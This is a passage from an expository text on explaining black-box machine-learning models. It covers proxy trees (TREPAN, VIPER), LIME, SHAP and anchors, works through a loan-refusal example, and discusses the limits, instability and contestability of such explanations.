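2. Find the leaf where a further question could improve fidelity most. This is the one with the highest value of $\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$, where reach is the share of cases that arrive at that leaf.
3. Generate random cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that leaf, and have the network classify them. Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, to choose each question.
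4. Split the leaf using the question that best separates the network's answers. A question may take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions", such as two out of low income, heavy debts and late payments.
5. Stop splitting a leaf when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every case that reaches it. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

| Data | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a C4.5 tree trained on the records | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
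|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned from the records, and the difference was statistically significant on every data set except promoters. They also had fewer questions, 10 instead of 155 on the protein data, although each question could contain several conditions. These results show that learning from a network can produce a more accurate tree than learning from the raw records. They don't show that extraction would beat a modern optimal tree, because C4.5 is a greedy method and the heart data cover only 303 patients.

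Fidelity on the promoter data was much lower. The tree disagreed with the network on about one case in seven, and in those cases a biologist using the tree would have been explaining a prediction the network did not make. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it can generate unrealistic combinations, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, and fit the tree to the network's predictions for them.

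### VIPER

A network that plays a video game or balances a robot follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Imitating a policy is harder than imitating a classifier, because one wrong move can lead the proxy into situations that the network never encounters, and the proxy has no examples of these to learn from. An algorithm called DAGGER addresses this by letting the proxy act and recording what the network would have done in each situation the proxy reaches.

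Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add information about which moves matter. In the game of Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way costs nothing while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to pass. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each situation $s$ the weight

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network expects from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it expects if it first takes action $a$. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible move. VIPER repeats these steps:

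1. Play several games with the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Record the network's preferred action in every situation reached, and add these to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample of the examples in which situations with a high weight appear more often.
4. Train a decision tree on this sample.

After the last round, the method keeps the tree that plays best. Weighting helps because agreement with the network can be a poor predictor of performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a small problem in which always going left matches the best policy in all but one step but earns no reward, while always going right matches it in almost no steps but earns nearly the maximum.

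On Pong, VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and won every point, as the network did. A tree trained with DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The trees received numbers such as the ball's position and speed instead of pixels, so this result depends on having meaningful inputs. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

Later papers identify limits. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree approximates the network well, the extracted policy will perform poorly.

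### Proving what a tree will do

A tree of 769 nodes is too large to follow at a glance, but a computer can check it exhaustively because each path is a list of simple inequalities, which standard logic software can handle. Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node tree this way for a simplified version of Pong, in which the paddle plays against a wall. The tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games.

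They wrote the rules of the game and the tree as a single logical formula, together with the claim that the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within a fixed number of steps. They then used Z3, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, to look for a case where the claim was false. Z3 found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss, which the test games had not revealed. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree, Z3 proved that the tree would never lose. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

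The proof applies only to the tree. The network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it made others. To benefit from the guarantee, an engineer has to use the tree in place of the network, and the tree is then no longer a proxy. The tree can also have the same weaknesses as the network it was extracted from. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither the network nor the extracted tree would reliably settle into a steady position. The researchers had to extract another tree from a different controller to get one that did.

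### LIME

A small tree may describe the lender's policy well on average but be wrong about the refused applicant, for whom a local proxy would be better. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It looks for the readable model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(b(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

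The first term is the squared difference between the proxy and the black box, summed over altered versions $z$ of the case $x$. Versions closer to $x$ count more. $D$ measures distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ rises with complexity. The proxy does not use the original inputs. It receives $z'$, a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the case are still present. LIME works as follows:

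1. Divide the case into parts that mean something to a person, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Switch off random selections of these parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on each altered case, and weight the result by its closeness to the original.
4. Choose a fixed number of parts, such as ten, and fit a linear model that uses only those.

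To test whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review. They could see which words these models used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features for simple models, but nobody can run the same check on a model too complex to read.

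LIME can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. A classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on test data. For one message, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

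The parts chosen to represent the input limit what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels brownish photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain this label, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. A linear proxy can also fail if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained.

### A linear proxy for the loan decision

Suppose the lender's black box uses both debts and late payments, unlike the network in the earlier example. For the refused applicant, let $a = 1$ if the high debts stay in the file and $a = 0$ if the lender replaces them with the average value. Define $b$ the same way for late payments. Income stays fixed, so the file has only four versions, and the lender can run the black box on all of them. The lender halves a version's weight for each replaced value.

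| High debts ($a$) | Late payments ($b$) | Black box | Weight | Linear proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The proxy is $c + w_a a + w_b b$, and its weighted error is

$$(0.71 - c - w_a - w_b)^2 + 0.5(0.40 - c - w_a)^2 + 0.5(0.35 - c - w_b)^2 + 0.25(0.20 - c)^2$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each of the three unknowns is zero, which gives

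$$\begin{aligned} 2.25c + 1.5w_a + 1.5w_b &= 1.135\\ 1.5c + 1.5w_a + w_b &= 0.910\\ 1.5c + w_a + 1.5w_b &= 0.885 \end{aligned}$$

The solution is approximately $0.13 + 0.31a + 0.26b$. High debts raise the black box's output by $0.71 - 0.35 = 0.36$ if the late payments stay in the file, and by $0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20$ if they do not. The first comparison has twice the weight of the second, so the coefficient for debts is $(2 \times 0.36 + 0.20)/3 \approx 0.31$.

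### Shapley values

The proxy gives the applicant 0.69 instead of 0.71, so its explanation does not quite add up to the decision. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, whose contributions always add up. It uses the same kind of additive model as LIME, with $M$ features that are either present ($z'_i = 1$) or absent:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

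The contributions $\phi_i$ are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. If $v(S)$ is the black box's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. With two features there are two orders. If debts come first, they raise the output from 0.20 to 0.40, and if they come second, from 0.35 to 0.71. Therefore

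$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(0.20 + 0.36) = 0.28, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12(0.15 + 0.31) = 0.23$$

Added to the starting value of 0.20, these contributions give exactly 0.71. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A second property, missingness, requires absent features to receive no credit. The third, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its credit must not fall. They show that Shapley values are the only contributions in an additive model that satisfy all three.

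The linear proxy and the Shapley values differ only because of the weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and uses the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, so the proxy has to match the black box in those two cases. In the loan example, this forces it through 0.71 and 0.20, and it spreads the remaining error equally over the other two cases. It gives 0.48 where the black box gives 0.40, and 0.43 where the black box gives 0.35.

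With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so the lender could not run them all for every applicant. Kernel SHAP, the version based on this regression, estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

### The interaction that both explanations hide

High debts alone add 0.20 to the baseline, and late payments alone add 0.15. If their effects were separate, the two together would raise the output to 0.55, but the black box gives 0.71. The extra 0.16 is an interaction. Shapley values divide it equally, adding 0.08 to each feature's contribution. The linear proxy adds about 0.11 to each and lowers the constant to compensate. Neither explanation shows that the interaction exists.

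This could mislead the applicant. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 0.42. The black box would give the applicant 0.35 without the high debts and 0.40 without the late payments, so either change would be enough. But subtracting each factor's Shapley value from 0.71 gives 0.43 and 0.48, which suggests that the applicant must make both changes. The linear proxy is right about the debts but wrong about the late payments, although its weighted $R^2$ on the four cases is 0.97.

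Adding the term $ab$ would solve the problem here, because $0.20 + 0.20a + 0.15b + 0.16ab$ reproduces all four outputs exactly. But 20 features have 190 possible pairs, and an explanation that listed them all would no longer be easy to read.

### Anchors

An if-then rule can express the interaction without a separate term. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed such rules in 2018 and called them anchors, because the decision should stay the same as long as the conditions in the rule hold, whatever happens to the other features. They judge a rule $A$ for a case $x$ by two quantities:

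$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(b(z) = b(x) \mid A(z)\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(A(z)\big)$$

Here $b(z)$ is the black box's decision on a randomly generated case $z$, and $A(z)$ means that $z$ meets the conditions. Among cases that meet the conditions, precision is the share that receive the same decision. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. The search adds conditions until the estimated precision passes a threshold such as 95%, and gives priority to rules with high coverage.

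Suppose the lender generates 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 have debts above 40% of income. The black box refuses 100 of those 250, so the rule "debts above 40%" has a precision of only 40%. Adding the condition "at least two late payments" narrows the group to 80 applicants, of whom the black box refuses 77. The combined rule has a precision of 96% and a coverage of 8%. From it, the applicant learns that these two facts together were enough for a refusal. The coverage also shows that the rule applies to few other people, a kind of limit that a linear proxy does not specify.

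However, the rule gives no information about applicants who fall outside it. Someone who clears one late payment no longer meets the conditions, but the black box might still refuse them for another reason. Precision and coverage also depend on how the lender generates the applicants.

### Neighbourhood, baseline and scale

For the same black box and applicant, the explanation from LIME or SHAP depends on several choices the user makes, including the neighbourhood. In the loan example, if all four cases have equal weight, as with a very wide kernel, the linear proxy's coefficients are 0.28 for debts and 0.23 for late payments, the same as the Shapley values. As the kernel narrows, they approach 0.36 and 0.31, the effects of removing each feature from the actual file. Both pairs of figures are correct, but they measure different effects.

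The baseline determines what "absent" means. Comparing the applicant's debts with the average is not the same as comparing them with zero, or with those of a typical approved applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three ways to define the value $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula:

- The single-reference value replaces the absent features with one fixed set of values, such as averages.
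- The marginal value replaces them with values from many other people's records and averages the outputs.
- The conditional value averages only over people who share the features that are present.

The marginal and conditional values always agree only if the features are independent, which debts and late payments are not. Consider again a network that uses debts and ignores late payments. Suppose its average output is 0.20, and it gives 0.71 to anyone with debts as high as the applicant's. The marginal method gives late payments a value of 0, since changing them never changes the output. But if people with two late payments tend to have heavy debts, the network's average output for them might be 0.40. The conditional method then gives late payments

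$$\tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.20) + (0.71-0.71)\big] = 0.10$$

and debts the remaining 0.41. An auditor who wants to know what the network uses should choose the marginal method, even though it tests some unrealistic applicants. The conditional method avoids those applicants but mixes the network's behaviour with correlations in the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional averages. They then approximate these by treating the features as independent, which in practice gives the marginal version.

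Users must also choose a scale. LIME fits a straight line to probabilities, so its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting log-odds instead, which have no such limits but are further from the probability a person sees. The scale also changes how strong the interaction looks. Late payments make the effect of high debts 1.8 times as large in probabilities (0.36 instead of 0.20), but only about 1.5 times as large in log-odds (1.51 instead of 0.98).

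### Local proxies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to improve local proxies by replacing the straight line or by choosing better inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the line with a neural decision tree. The method fits an ordinary decision tree around the case, converts it into a small neural network with the same structure, and trains it further so that its sharp thresholds become gradual. The paper compares this proxy with linear and ordinary tree proxies on eight data sets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. Fidelity below is $R^2$. Stability is the average similarity between the lists of feature weights from repeated runs, where 1 means they always agree.

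| Data | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, but the linear proxy had higher fidelity on Ames house prices. The California results also show that stability is not evidence of fidelity, since the linear proxy gave almost the same explanation every time while missing most of what the black box did. The neural tree is harder to read than an ordinary tree because its gradual thresholds send a case partly down several branches at once. A rule taken from a single path therefore only approximates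 the proxy's output.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) present HF-LIME, which changes both the proxy and the inputs. Its proxy is made of straight pieces joined at bends, so the effect of debts could be flat up to 40% of income and rise after that. It generates cases close to the applicant instead of generating them everywhere and giving distant ones little weight. The researchers tested HF-LIME on five data sets with three kinds of black box and scored every method on 50,000 newly generated cases.

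HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, an earlier method that generates nearby cases in the same way but keeps the straight line, had already reduced LIME's error by 47%, so much of the improvement seems to come from better inputs. On credit data, with a neural network as the black box and LIME's default kernel width, the bends hardly helped. HF-LIME's RMSE was 0.308, compared with 0.321 for LEMON and 0.650 for LIME. An error of 0.308 in a probability is far too large for an explanation of one person's refusal. With a kernel width of 0.1, HF-LIME's error fell to 0.009, but that proxy describes only applicants who are almost identical to the one refused.

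A straight line can also do well if it is fitted near the boundary between approval and refusal. If an applicant is far from that boundary, small changes to the file never change the decision, so they reveal little about what would. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for the boundary directly. It generates 150 cases near the applicant and changes each one slightly until the black box's decision flips. It then changes each altered case until the decision flips back. Finally, it fits a linear classifier to the resulting 150 pairs of cases, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

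Over six data sets and three kinds of neural network, one version of ABLE averaged an $R^2$ of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. Khadka and colleagues measured stability by adding a little noise to the case and checking how far the five most important features stayed the same. Three versions scored between 0.915 and 0.932, and LIME scored 0.878. These three use gradients to find the boundary, so the lender would need access to the network's parameters. A fourth version needs only queries, but its average $R^2$ was lower, at 0.831.

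The difference in fidelity probably overstates ABLE's advantage, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on cases from its own neighbourhood. They also chose a small radius for ABLE after finding that its fidelity fell as the radius grew. Shrestha and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect, since all the methods had to match the black box over the same region. A lender that reports a proxy's fidelity should therefore state how far from the applicant it tested the proxy and how it generated the test cases.

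## When a proxy misrepresents the original model

Nearly every proxy disagrees with its black box on some cases. Rudin argues that this is unavoidable and defeats the proxy's purpose. If a proxy matched the black box on every case, the lender could use it to make the decisions and wouldn't need the black box. A proxy gives a wrong account of each case where the two disagree, so one with 90% fidelity is wrong about one decision in ten. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the black box. The lender also has to check two models for faults instead of one.

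The lender can partly resolve this dilemma by running both models on the applicant's file. If the black box rejects the application and the proxy approves it, the lender knows not to use the proxy's explanation. But agreement on one file does not show that the models would still agree if the applicant's debts were lower, or that they based their decisions on the same factors.

An approximation can also be useful without being right everywhere. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares proxies to scientific models. Engineers use Newton's physics for most everyday work, although it is inaccurate at very large and very small scales, and GPS satellites need corrections from general relativity. A description of every subatomic particle would be more accurate, but nobody could compute or understand it.

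The comparison Mittelstadt and colleagues make, though not a reply to Rudin, suggests when a proxy that is sometimes wrong can be trusted. Engineers know where Newton's laws fail, and the user of a proxy likewise needs to know where it matches the black box, where it does not, and where nobody has checked. For example, a lender might have tested a local proxy for debts between 40% and 50% of income but not for debts of 30%, the level the applicant may be aiming for. Mittelstadt and colleagues think approximations can be extremely useful to experts who know these limits but can mislead people who do not. They add that researchers in the field generally avoid testing and documenting the limits.

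The two positions are compatible if they concern different users. An engineer looking for faults can use a proxy that is right nine times in ten, because the engineer can check each suspected fault on the black box. The refused applicant has only the explanation and cannot check it this way.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong features

The late-payment rule in the earlier example matched nine decisions in ten while using the wrong feature. A proxy can also match every tested decision this way. Suppose the black box refuses anyone with debts above 40% of income and uses nothing else. The proxy refuses anyone with two or more late payments. The lender compares them on six applicants:

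| Debts | Late payments | Black box | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| 31% | 1 | Approve | Approve |
| 38% | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| 45% | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 52% | 3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60% | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |

The proxy's fidelity is 100%, although the two models have no feature in common.

Testing more applicants would not help if heavy debts and late payments always occurred together. The lender would have to invent an applicant with only one of the two, such as debts of 45% and no late payments. A single query with that applicant would show that the proxy differs from the original model. With 20 correlated features, there are far more combinations to separate, and a lender that tests only real applicants, to avoid unrealistic files, may never see the cases where the proxy and the original model differ.

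Rudin thinks a well-known accusation against COMPAS rested on this mistake. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model cannot fit a curved effect of age, for example, so it may assign part of that effect to race, which is correlated with age in these data. This objection shows only that the linear model could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, not that COMPAS is fair or ignores race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, so that readers do not assume the black box uses the same features.

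The problem also arises without a proxy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree and finds that SHAP can still attribute those predictions to different features, depending on the type of model.

### What an explanation rules out

A more modest test is whether an explanation reveals anything about the black box beyond the decision itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a definition. The applicant starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the black box could be, such as all decision trees. The output of 0.71 rules out every model that would give this file a different number, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation also rules out every model that would have received a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. For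 a random sample $S$ of other files, the explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $\mathcal{F}|_S$ contains every list of outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce for the files in $S$. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a pattern of outputs for other people that was possible before.

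Two small trees show how an explanation can fail this test. Both use only debts and income, and both give the applicant 0.71.

- Tree A asks one question. It gives 0.71 to the quarter of applicants with debts above 40%, and 0.03 to everyone else.
- Tree B gives 0.71 to anyone with debts between 44.99% and 45.01%. It gives about 0.20 to anyone else with an income between 31,990 and 32,010. Of the remaining applicants, the poorer half get 0.40 and the richer half get 0.

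| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value for the applicant's debts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SHAP value for the applicant's income | 0 | 0 |
| Output for debts of 50%, income of 90,000 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Output for debts of 20%, income of 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Tree B ignores the debts of almost everyone, yet the applicant receives the same explanation from both trees. This is possible because SHAP combines the applicant's values with other people's. Apart from the overall average, it depends only on outputs for files with exactly the applicant's debts or exactly the applicant's income. Tree B treats those files differently from all others. (Small adjustments to its outputs make the average and the SHAP values exact.)

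If a tree can contain any number of questions, then for any finite list of other applicants and any outputs for them, some tree produces those outputs and still gives the refused applicant the same SHAP values. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any outputs for those applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that this remains true for any finite number of explanations, so comparing explanations with a thousand other applicants would not help. It even holds for additive models if their curves can jump any number of times. SHAP correctly reports how far the debts curve is above its average at 45%, but the curve could still have any value at 44%.

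Suppose the applicant knows that the lender's tree has only one split. Tree B is then impossible. Income contributes nothing and debts contribute 0.51, so the split must be on debts, and everyone with the same debts must get 0.71 whatever their income. The applicant can also work out that the average output is $0.71 - 0.51 = 0.20$. Since probabilities cannot be negative, at most $0.20/0.71$, or 28%, of applicants can be on the same side of the split as this applicant.

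Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative whenever the tree's depth is limited to some $K$. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ leaves. A long enough list of other applicants can use up all of them, so none remain for narrow strips like those in tree B.

Much the same is true of anchors. Suppose a rule has a precision of 96%, so that 96% of the people who meet it are refused. An unrestricted tree can make any decisions for a finite list of those people and still reach 96% by adjusting its decisions for the others. Limiting the tree's depth again makes the explanation informative. A precision of 100% is informative even for unrestricted trees, because everyone who meets the rule must then be refused. But in practice, the search for anchors estimates precision from a sample, which cannot distinguish 100% from 99.99%.

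Counterfactual explanations have a comparable weakness. Each gives a file similar to the applicant's that would have received the opposite decision. If it is the nearest such file, every closer file must get the applicant's decision, but practical search methods don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

The definition is strict in that it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An anchor with 96% precision is useful by ordinary standards, since a randomly chosen person who meets the rule has a 96% chance of refusal. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic conclusions like this to future work. The definition is also lenient in another respect. No path through tree B has more than five questions, so a lender's guarantee that its own tree has the same limit would make SHAP informative without ruling out tree B. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary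 but far from sufficient, and they recommend giving people information about how simple or stable the model is along with the explanation.

### When a small tree can imitate a complex model

Günther and colleagues suspect that only models that are already simple have useful local explanations for every case. A related problem for global proxies is whether a small enough approximation exists. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) prove that there are exactly three possibilities when a decision tree imitates a yes-or-no classifier. Their main example is a disk, which is the shape we would get if the lender plotted applicants by debts and income and the black box approved those inside a circle.

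1. If the tree can ask only about debts, no number of questions is enough. Two applicants with the same debts can be on opposite sides of the circle's edge, and the tree cannot tell them apart.
2. If each question can divide the plot along any straight line, a tree can imitate the circle as closely as the lender wants. But no fixed depth is enough for every population, because the tree needs more lines as more applicants crowd around the edge.
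3. If there are never any applicants in a narrow band around the edge, a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits inside that band. A tree of fixed depth can then reproduce every decision.

In the third case there is a constant $\kappa$ such that

$$\text{depth}(\varepsilon \mid P) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every population } P \text{ and every error } \varepsilon > 0$$

where $\text{depth}(\varepsilon \mid P)$ is the smallest depth at which some tree disagrees with the black box on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the population. One might expect intermediate cases, in which the required depth grows slowly as the lender demands more fidelity. Bressan and colleagues show that there are none, provided the set of allowed questions is not too flexible. For more flexible sets, they prove only that the depth grows no faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

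The proof has two cases, depending on whether trees of some fixed depth can do slightly better than guessing on every population. If they can, a majority vote among a fixed number of these trees classifies every case in a finite sample correctly, and results from sampling theory extend this to the population with an error as small as desired. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree. If no fixed depth is enough, then for each depth there is a population on which trees of that depth can't do even slightly better than guessing, and a mixture of these populations is a counterexample to every proposed rate of growth in depth.

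The theorem does not help a lender find the tree, and $\kappa$ could be far too large for anyone to read the tree. Although a lender deals with only one population at a time, the second case matters because that population can change. If this year's applicants include more borderline cases than last year's, a tree of the same size may imitate the black box much less closely.

### Explanations from different methods

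A user who can't see the black box's real reasons can still notice when two explanations of the same decision conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One data scientist described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against the refusal according to another.

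The interviewees cared mostly about which features came first, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured, among other things, the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If one method lists debts, income and late payments, and another lists debts, age and late payments, their feature agreement for $k=3$ is 2/3. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The researchers compared two methods that perturb the input (LIME and SHAP) and four that use gradients.

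| Task | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic | Most pairs of the six methods | Rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words |
| Predicting COMPAS risk groups with a neural network | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs ranked features in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
| Recognising objects, by image patch | LIME and SHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Recognising objects, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

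Disagreement was also greater on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven, perhaps because a longer list of features can be ordered in more ways. Disagreement was about the same for neural networks as for logistic regression, or greater.

Two explanations of a prediction can disagree without either being wrong. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), all six models predicted that a shipment would go by air. For most of them, the quantity ordered had a positive SHAP value for this prediction but a negative LIME coefficient. SHAP compares the actual quantity with those of other shipments, whereas LIME measures the effect of a small change. Similarly, a black box's estimate of the risk of default might rise steeply with debts up to 43% of income and then dip slightly. For the applicant, whose debts are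 45% of income, SHAP would show that the debts raised the estimate, while LIME would show that slightly higher debts would lower it. Both would be correct, but an applicant who saw only the LIME explanation might think they should borrow more.

Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had met such conflicts at work how they resolved them, and few had a principled way to choose. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the most recently published one, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but it is plausible that no standard procedure exists, since the right method depends on what the user wants to know.

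*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that different explanation methods agree about it. That could spare users some confusion, but it changes the model that needed explaining, and methods that agree can still all be wrong.

### Different explanations from one method

A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. SHAP fills in absent features from a sample of other people's records, so a new sample can change the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whom a neural network refuses a loan with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run on the same network, applicant and decision, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit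 history.

That case is extreme. In the German credit data it comes from, the usual leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs with this type of network. On a larger data set of 45,000 borrowers, two runs produced different leading features 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations could be unstable even for high-confidence predictions.

The contributions changed little between runs. If three features contribute 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10, tiny changes can reorder them. A lender that monitored only the size of the changes would find nothing wrong, even though applicants received different lists of reasons.

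Making the runs agree is not enough. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the sample with a few typical records, which made the results much more repeatable. On the larger data set, however, the top three features then differed substantially from those based on all the training records in 78–90% of comparisons. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the rankings vary. A single run over 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per prediction, so a lender could easily do five runs for a disputed decision.

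LIME's explanations also vary between runs, though the main reasons they give don't always change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how sorting numerical inputs into ranges affects LIME's explanations. With five or more ranges, the effect was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs. The top-ranked features stayed the same throughout.

### Disputes with the lender

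These choices matter more when the lender both supplies the explanation and has an interest in the outcome. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues studied such situations in 2022 and found, according to Günther and colleagues, that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts. A lender that does not want to discuss how it treats debts could choose a method, baseline or run that lists late payments first. Each possible explanation would be the genuine output of a standard method, so the applicant would struggle to show that the choice was improper. A lender can also build a proxy that makes a biased model look harmless.

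Even an accurate explanation may not help an applicant overturn a refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which the applicant accepts the decision and changes their circumstances to get a different one. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and the model may have made an error. But the explanation shows only that the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applications, so the refusal itself could still be correct.

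Freiesleben and colleagues propose evidence that bears directly on the decision. The applicant could show that the file contained a mistake and that the model would approve the corrected version, or submit facts the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Further evidence comes from the Rashomon set. Suppose the lender's training process could equally well have produced any of 100 models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, assuming that the file is accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

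To use such evidence, the applicant needs to see the data in the file, query the model with altered inputs and learn how much equally good models disagree. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" but cannot check that reason or find out how the lender treated similar people.

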